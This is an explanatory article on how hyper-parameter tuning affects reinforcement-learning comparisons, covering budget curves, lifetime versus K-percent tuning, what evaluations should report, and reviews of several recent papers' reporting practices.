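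In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by deliberately favouring the established algorithm. They compared SAC with six variants on 14 tasks, in about 27,000 training runs. On each task, they tested each algorithm with about 64 random hyper-parameter settings, drawn from ranges centred on a setting tuned for standard SAC. Some variants also had extra hyper-parameters, so the same number of trials covered their possible settings more thinly.

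Under these conditions, a win for a variant is stronger evidence than a loss. The variant SAC-λ-R clearly beat SAC on continuous control. It learns from stored sequences of several steps instead of the single steps SAC uses. The variants that did no better than SAC might have improved with hyper-parameter ranges chosen for them, and so might PPO, which Kleuker and colleagues included for reference under the same protocol.

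Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials favours those whose trials need more computation. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* reports that SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 actions. Its learned simulator needed about 32 milliseconds per frame, compared with 0.4 milliseconds per step for the real Atari emulator, so generating the 15.2 million simulated steps in one training run would take more than five days. A laboratory could train Rainbow with many different settings using the computation needed for one SimPLe trial, so giving both algorithms equal computation would favour Rainbow.

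Holding computing time equal would make sense for video games, where real experience takes less computing than imagined experience. On a physical robot, 100,000 actions might cost more than three weeks of computing, so it would be better to hold the amount of real experience equal. That amount should include the experience used for tuning. If an agent learns a task in 100,000 actions after a search with 50 full-length trials, finding and training it took 5.1 million actions.

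Methods that learn from fixed datasets have the same problem. They are meant for situations where trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous, but researchers often tune them by trying out policies. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) warn that this online tuning is often extensive and undocumented, which makes methods hard to compare. Their evaluation protocol makes explicit how much online tuning each method gets. A full search in JumpStart used 20,000 episodes of the real task per algorithm and dataset (200 trials with 100 test episodes each), so it was far from offline by this standard.

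The cross-environment benchmark described earlier requires each algorithm to use one setting for all tasks. In a related test, Kleuker and colleagues chose a setting on all tasks but one, then scored it on the remaining task. On continuous control, SAC-λ-R kept about 75% of the score it reached with separate tuning for each task, while PPO lost more than half. Such comparisons are useful to someone who plans to reuse a setting on new tasks, but they would be unfair to an algorithm whose users have one task and plenty of time to tune for it.

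### Budget curves

A comparison at one fixed budget can hide the fact that another budget would produce a different winner. Dodge and colleagues proposed a solution for language-processing research in 2019, which was to report the expected best score for every number of random trials. Suppose an experimenter has tried N settings, with scores sorted from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. If someone draws n of these settings at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

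B(n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N. The term (i/N)ⁿ is the probability that all n draws come from the i lowest-scoring settings. Subtracting ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ leaves the probability that the best draw is setting i.

Take five settings that score 50, 50, 52, 70 and 96. After one draw, the expected best score is just their average, 63.6. After five draws, the best score so far is:

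- 96 with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672
- 70 with probability 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.250
- 52 with probability 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ = 0.068
- 50 with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.010

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an expected score of 86.1. This is well below 96 because five draws with replacement miss the best setting a third of the time.

Kleuker and colleagues use a version without repeats, which averages the best score over all possible groups of n different settings. The two versions give:

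| Number of draws | With repeats | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 96.0 |

A random search over continuous ranges almost never draws the same setting twice, so the version with repeats is too low on average. The version without repeats avoids this bias, but its last point is the highest score observed, which can depend on one lucky trial. Trying many more settings than the largest budget on the curve helps with either version.

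Suppose a second algorithm scores 75 with every setting. It is ahead after one or two trials and behind from the third trial onwards. A comparison with two trials per algorithm would therefore have a different winner from one with ten, even though each gives both algorithms the same number of trials. The two budget curves would show where the order changes.

Kleuker and colleagues plot the expected score of the best setting shared by all tasks against the number of tuning trials. On continuous control, SAC-λ-R led at every number of trials. On tasks with discrete actions, the curves of SAC and several variants overlapped almost completely. PQN, a relative of DQN, gained the most from further trials on these tasks, so a comparison with very few trials would have underestimated it.

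Budget curves need no extra training if the experimenter has run a random search and kept all the scores. They still depend on the search ranges, because widening a range to include bad values lowers the whole curve. Selection bias also inflates them, especially at large budgets, if each score comes from only a few runs. Because they describe random search, they give little information about how quickly a good Bayesian search would improve. Plotting performance against hours of computation or amount of experience, instead of number of trials, would also account for some trials using more computation or experience than others.

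### The case against tuning over a whole lifetime

All these rules allow a search before the agent's real run begins, but some agents will have to learn where a full search is impossible. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that controls a water-treatment plant. Its designers may have some time to try out settings at the plant, but they can't run the agent for years with one setting, then go back to the beginning and try the next. Yet researchers who study such agents in simulation run every setting for the agent's whole lifetime and report the best.

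Mesbahi and colleagues object that this lets the designer use knowledge of the future. For example, if a task changes very little, the search will pick settings that suit an unchanging task. An agent that has to keep adapting for an unknown length of time should not get this help.

One proposal is to tune on only the first k percent of the agent's lifetime. If the experiment lasts n steps, each hyper-parameter setting runs for 0.01 × k × n steps. The experimenter then picks the best setting and runs it unchanged for all n steps with several seeds. With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, each setting runs for only the first 100,000 steps during tuning.

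When DQN was tuned on 1% of its lifetime, it did well at first in two tasks, and then its performance collapsed. In one task, it moved a paddle to catch falling objects while the experimenters swapped two entries of its observations every 10,000 steps. In the other, it had to keep a pole balanced on a cart. The rules of the pole task never changed, so a changing environment can't be the whole explanation. Mesbahi and colleagues tried three ways of picking the best hyper-parameter setting, including judging each by its worst seed, and none prevented the collapse.

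A short search favours settings that learn fast. On the catching task, the selected learning rate was 0.001 when the search covered 1% of the agent's lifetime and 0.0001 when it covered all of it. On the pole task, the selected exploration rate was 0.01 after the short search and 0.1 after the full one. Performance generally improved as the search covered more of the lifetime.

Tuning on a larger share of the agent's lifetime was not always enough to find hyper-parameters that worked well over all of it. In Jelly Bean World, an endless grid full of items to collect, the reward for some items switched between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. The search for DQN covered 20% of the lifetime, which included both rewards. The tuned agent again learned faster at first but did worse over its lifetime than an agent with hyper-parameters from earlier work.

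SAC had a similar problem when a simulated four-legged robot had to switch from walking to running halfway through. With settings chosen by a short search on walking, SAC did better than with its default settings early on but then learned almost nothing about running. The length of the search may not be the only reason, because the search allowed the agent to store at most 10,000 experiences, while the default is 1 million. The search could not have chosen the default even if it had covered the whole run.

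Mesbahi and colleagues then added techniques meant to keep neural networks able to learn. Most helped, but none was best everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within the network, was the most reliable on the pole task but failed in Jelly Bean World. A penalty for moving the network's weights far from their initial values worked best for DQN in Jelly Bean World but made SAC worse on the robot. The search in Jelly Bean World also tuned the strength of this penalty, so it had more settings to choose from than the search for plain DQN.

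These experiments show that a short search can select settings that fail later. They are weaker evidence that DQN itself is unsuited to long tasks, because a designer who knew about the problem could choose a lower learning rate than the one the short search selects. The experimenter also chooses k, and Mesbahi and colleagues suggest testing several values. But their argument against lifetime tuning doesn't depend on these results. Lifetime tuning requires many complete lifetimes, so its results describe a situation that an agent with only one lifetime will never be in.

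When an agent can be tuned while in use, its score should include the episodes spent searching for a better setting. Suppose a two-button agent earns 58 points per episode with its default setting. A search takes 200 episodes and finds a setting that earns 62, but the agent averages only 53 points during the search because many of the settings it tries are bad. The search therefore loses 200 × 5 = 1,000 points. The new setting gains 4 points per episode, so the agent needs another 250 episodes to make up the loss. If the agent runs for 1,000 episodes in total, it earns 60,200 points with the search and 58,000 without it. If it runs for only 400, it earns 23,000 with the search and 23,200 without it. Comparing only the 62 and 58 points per episode would make tuning look worthwhile in both cases.

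### When to quote the untuned score

The untuned score is the right one to report when the agent will run with its default settings. Its users may lack the time or knowledge to tune it, every trial may risk damage, or there may be no simulator and only one chance to run it. The best score from 200 trials in a new factory, for example, doesn't show how well an agent will do on its first day there. For a method that has to learn from recordings alone, the equivalent is its score with no online tuning.

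An untuned score is the wrong evidence for a claim about what an algorithm can learn, or about which of two algorithms is better after a proper search. In the Atari comparison, it would have been reasonable to tell users that Rainbow with its standard hyper-parameter values learns slowly from two hours of play, but it was a mistake to conclude that agents of Rainbow's type need far more experience than SimPLe.

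If users can run only a limited number of tuning trials, the most useful score is the one expected after that many trials. A team that can run five trials can use the budget curve's value at five, provided the team's search ranges are similar to those used to produce the curve.

A score from default settings is untuned only if nobody chose those defaults using the same task. Someone who runs DER unchanged for 100,000 actions on each of the 26 Atari games has done no tuning, but the score is still a tuned one, because van Hasselt and colleagues adapted DER's values to those games and that amount of experience. The same values would give an untuned score on a new game or with 50 million actions.

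## What an evaluation should report about tuning

Readers can choose between an untuned and a tuned score only if an evaluation reports both, along with how the tuned one was obtained. Most of this explanation fits in a short table, and omitting any part of it can lead readers to make a specific mistake.

### Scores and settings

An evaluation should report both default and tuned scores, along with chance level. With only the default score, a badly tuned algorithm can look incapable, while users who see only the tuned score may expect the same result from the code as shipped. Both scores should come from the same test seeds and the same length of training, because otherwise tuning may not explain the whole gap. Evaluators should also say where the default values came from, since somebody may already have tuned them on the same task.

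The list of hyper-parameters should include the ones that nobody changed. Suppose an experimenter takes the agent with a switch rate and tunes how much it trusts each outcome, but leaves the switch rate at 0. The agent stays near 50% at every setting tried. A reader who sees only the tuned hyper-parameter would conclude that a thorough search had failed, because the report doesn't show that the search left out the one value that mattered. Writing "all others at default" isn't enough, because defaults can change between versions of a library.

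### The search

A search range is hard to interpret without its scale. If 20 random trials sample learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a linear scale, only about two will be below 0.01, compared with about 13 on a logarithmic scale. A reader who doesn't know the scale may think the search covered low learning rates when it hardly tried any.

Readers can also use the range to check whether the best value was at the edge. Patterson and colleagues recommend that experimenters make this check themselves and widen the range if necessary before starting the final runs. They advise doing the same after an automatic search.

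An evaluation should report the search method's settings, such as the number of random trials before Bayesian optimisation begins and the rule for stopping weak runs. The stopping rule matters because a search with 200 trials uses less compute than 200 full runs if most trials end after a tenth of the training. The reported number of trials should also include those run by hand, even if they served only to choose the search ranges.

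Readers need to know how many tuning trials and how much computation each agent in a comparison received. If one agent had 200 trials and another had five, the first may have scored higher because it was tuned more.

An evaluation should report the selection metric, which is the score used to choose the hyper-parameters. It could be final performance or the average over training, and it could come from the last version of the agent or from the best version saved during training. Without this information, readers may blame an algorithm for poor final performance when its hyper-parameters were chosen for fast early learning.

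### The runs

Using different seeds for tuning and testing keeps a lucky score from being mistaken for a typical one. Eimer and colleagues warn against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on test seeds. Publishing the seed numbers also lets later researchers avoid tuning on the test seeds.

Evaluators should report how many runs failed and how the average accounts for them. Suppose eight of ten runs average 95% and the other two diverge. The overall average is 95% if the failures are left out, but 86% if they are counted at a chance level of 50%. According to Patterson and colleagues, researchers who test rats in water mazes commonly exclude poor performers because they know of genes that impair rats on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no such explanation for a bad run, so they should be cautious about dropping outliers. This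 caution doesn't apply to a run that ended in a power cut, because the experimenter can repeat it with the same seed.

The spread across seeds indicates how reliable the chosen setting is, and the spread across settings indicates how hard it was to find, so an evaluation should report them separately. If the search was random, a file with every trial's score lets readers plot the expected best score for each tuning budget.

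Readers also need the exact final hyper-parameter values and the code, including the code for the search. Without these, someone who gets a different score can't tell whether the published result was a fluke or their own version of the agent differs from the original.

### The published checklist

Eimer and colleagues published a 17-item checklist for papers that tune reinforcement-learning agents. It covers the search thoroughly but includes much less about the results:

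| Item | In the checklist? |
|---|---|
| Default and tuned scores | No |
| Every hyper-parameter, including fixed ones | Partly: final settings and code, but no separate entry for fixed values |
| Search ranges and scales | Yes |
| Search method and its own settings | Partly: the software package and the method |
| Trials and computation per agent | Yes |
| Selection metric | Yes |
| Tuning and test seeds | Yes, with their numbers |
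| Failed and diverged runs | No |
| Spread across seeds | No, but the introduction refers readers to Agarwal and colleagues |
| Spread across settings | No |
| Final values and code | Yes, with software versions and hardware |

The paper's main text recommends reporting the search method's own settings, but the checklist has no separate entry for them. Eimer's conference slides, *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them*, also recommend reporting these settings.

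Several items concern fairness between algorithms. Authors have to state whether all the algorithms had the same tuning budget, the same ranges for shared hyper-parameters and, if the budget was measured in hours, comparable hardware. For tasks with separate training and test versions, such as a game with new levels for the test, authors also have to confirm that they tuned only on the training version.

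If authors reuse someone else's hyperparameter setting, Eimer and colleagues want them to report its source and how it was tuned, or to retune the algorithm if they can't find out. In their own experiments, they couldn't compare tuning budgets on simulated robot tasks because the source of their PPO baseline included no explanation of how the baseline was tuned.

The checklist covers the procedure, so an evaluation also needs a fuller account of the results. An author could complete all 17 items without revealing that the agent scores at chance level with its default hyper-parameters, or that a quarter of the runs with the tuned setting failed.

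### A model report

In an invented example, a small neural network learning the simplified two-button task scores 52% with its default setting and 96% after tuning.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | One of two buttons always pays, swap every 100 trials; chance level 50%, best possible score 99% |
| Training and test | 20,000 presses of training, then 2,000 test presses with learning and exploration switched off |
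| Scores | Default 52%, tuned 96%, both averaged over the same 20 test seeds |
| Default values | Learning rate 0.00001, exploration rate 0.1, batch size 32; copied from a video-game agent and never tuned on this task |
| Search ranges | Learning rate 0.000001 to 1 (logarithmic scale); exploration rate 0 to 0.3 (linear scale); batch size 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Fixed hyper-parameters | Discount factor 0; memory of one press; one hidden layer of 32 units; plain gradient descent; one update per press |
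| Search method | Random search with search seed 7 and no early stopping, after three trials by hand to choose the ranges |
| Trials and computation | 40 settings with five runs each, plus three runs by hand; 203 runs of one minute each on one processor core |
| Selection metric | Accuracy over 2,000 test presses at the end of training, averaged over five runs |
| Seeds | Tuning seeds 0 to 4, test seeds 100 to 119 |
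| Failed runs | In the search, every run with four of the 40 settings diverged; in the final test, one of 20 tuned runs diverged and no default runs did; diverged runs count as 50% |
| Spread across seeds | Default: 49% to 56%; tuned: 19 runs between 97% and 99%, one at 50% |
| Spread across settings | Nine settings scored at least 90%, 12 scored between 60% and 90%, and 19 scored below 60% |
| Final values | Learning rate 0.03, exploration rate 0.08, batch size 16 |
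| Code | Public scripts for the search and the test, with all trial scores and library versions |

If the evaluation left out the default score, readers would expect the code as shipped to score 96%. Someone who ran it and got 52% might suspect a bug or doubt the published result.

If a report leaves out the fixed hyper-parameters, readers won't know that the network has a memory of one press, meaning it receives the previous press and its outcome as input. They might then build a network without this input. With learning and exploration off during the test, that network presses the same button every time and scores 50%, even with the published learning rate. The readers would wrongly conclude that the tuned values don't work.

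One of the 20 tuned runs diverged, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. If the evaluators had dropped that run without reporting it, the tuned average would be 98.4%, every remaining run would score at least 97%, and readers would conclude that training always succeeds.

### Reporting in cybersecurity research

Many published papers report far less than this. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed research that applies deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to cybersecurity. They found 1,603 papers in three databases after removing duplicates. They kept the 363 that appeared in a highly ranked venue, or that came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year.

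From these they selected 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, whose main contribution was to apply deep reinforcement learning to a security problem, such as detecting intrusions or disguising malware. They left out surveys and systems in which several agents learn together. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and if the evidence was ambiguous they settled on the milder verdict. The table shows how many papers reported each kind of information:

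| Information | Missing | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-parameters | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Evidence that learning had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |

More than half the papers therefore gave no information about whether another training run would have produced a similar result. The sample covers influential papers in one applied field, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

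Reporting on tuning is probably even worse than the first row suggests. McFadden and colleagues list the values that authors should publish, such as the learning rate, the network's layers and the length of training. Their list doesn't include search ranges, the number of trials or how authors chose the values, so a paper could count as complete without containing anything about tuning.

To show why hyper-parameters need reporting, McFadden and colleagues trained PPO to defend a simulated network of 13 computers against an intruder. They compared a default setting with three others, each of which changed only the learning rate, the discount factor or the clip range. With 20 runs per setting, performance differed drastically after 2.5 million steps. By then it had roughly levelled off with the default setting and the changed clip range, but it was still improving with the changed learning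 rate and the changed discount factor, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

McFadden and colleagues name the hyper-parameters they changed in this experiment but don't give the new values, so readers can't tell whether the changes were small or extreme. They also describe the base setting as the default of Stable Baselines3, a popular library. But in their table of values, PPO goes over each batch of experience six times, while the library's default is ten. A reader who used the library's defaults might therefore train a different agent.

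Another of their experiments shows the benefit of reporting the spread across seeds. The agent looked for security holes in websites, and the share it found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% when it was given a more detailed description of its current attack, with 20 runs for each description. The 95% intervals run from 59% to 91% and from 77% to 94%, which implies a standard error of about 8.6 points for the 10-point difference. The improvement could therefore easily be due to chance, although McFadden and colleagues call it significant. Readers can check that claim because the paper includes the intervals.

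### Equal trials and separate seeds

Some papers from 2026 describe their tuning in much more detail. In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for teams of agents whose members and tasks come and go, and tested it on simulated wildfires. They tuned their method and three rivals with 50 Optuna trials each, and reported the main search ranges, the selection metric, the chosen values, the hardware and an estimate of the total computation.

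This information lets readers check whether methods given the same number of trials were tuned equally well. For MOHITO, a method competing with PLATO, the search chose 32 hidden units and a batch size of 16, both the smallest values allowed. For DGN, another competing method, one of the two learning rates was at the bottom of its range. None of the corresponding values for PLATO was at the limit of its range. Wider ranges might therefore have helped the competing methods, but finding out by how much would require running the search again.

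The main omission is the variation between training runs. Saleh Abadi and colleagues used a single seed for the networks' initial weights. Each score is an average over 150 test episodes, using the three best versions of an agent saved in the second half of training. The error bars and significance tests therefore don't show how much the scores would change if the agents were retrained. In one condition on the largest training grid, PLATO's average return was 229 and the best learning rival's was 129. This gap may be too large to explain by chance variation in training, but the experiment didn't measure that variation. The main results also include only tuned scores, so readers can't see how much each method gained from the search.

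Pham and Dam (2026) were more careful about seeds in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*. Their method decides which of an agent's value estimates to update first after the rewards change. They scored each tuning trial on 30 seeds and used at least 1,000 separate seeds for their main curves. But they gave the search ranges and chosen values only in the accompanying code, so readers of the paper alone can't check whether a chosen value was at the edge of its range.

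Pham and Dam's results also show why the selection metric and the amount of computation matter. Their search minimised the error in the value estimates with a fixed number of updates per step. By that standard, the new method recovered from changes faster than the usual one, but its planning took more than twice as long. When both methods had equal time on a problem with 200 states and a known model of the environment, the usual method finished with an error of 0.024 and the new one with 0.345. A search under a time limit might have chosen different hyper-parameters, perhaps even a weight of zero for the new component, which turns the new method into the usual one.

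### When only a few runs are affordable

Training a large agent can take weeks, and few laboratories could repeat that for 40 settings and 20 test seeds. Eimer's slides call tuning cheap because 64 runs were enough, but some researchers have the compute for only one or two.

Most entries in the model report take no extra computation, though. Evaluators can record the search ranges, seeds and failed runs for even the smallest experiment. Repeated runs can also be a modest part of a project's total computation. Saleh Abadi and colleagues estimate three to five days of processor time for one training run and 6,000 to 10,000 days for the whole project. By these figures, four more seeds for each of the four main methods in all 12 training conditions would have added about 600 to 1,000 days, or roughly a tenth.

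With a dozen runs, an evaluator could try six new settings once each, then train both the default setting and the best new one three times with fresh seeds. If the two settings were equally good, all three tuned runs would beat all three default runs only one time in 20, so that result would be reasonable evidence that tuning helped on this task. It would give only a rough estimate of the gain, and it wouldn't show that the agent trains reliably, because three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

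If there is only one large run, a minimal report should contain:

- the complete setting, and whether each value came from smaller experiments, an earlier paper or a guess
- every earlier attempt at full size, including runs that someone stopped or restarted
- any changes to the setting during training
- the seed, the length of training and the learning curve
- the results of repeated tests of the trained agent, which usually take far less computation than training another one

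Evaluators who tuned a smaller agent or used shorter runs should report that search in full and state that they assumed its best values would carry over to the full evaluation. This is a substantial assumption, because the best values for short training on Atari games were often not the best for longer training.

An evaluation based on a single training run must also make a narrower claim. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis about how an algorithm behaves. A single successful run is a demonstration. If the two-button network had trained only once, its evaluators could write that "one agent, trained with the setting listed, chose correctly in 96% of 2,000 test presses", but not that the algorithm reaches 96%, because they wouldn't know its average score or how often it fails.

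If two methods were each trained only once, researchers could not claim that one is better unless the performance gap was much larger than the usual variation between seeds in similar experiments.
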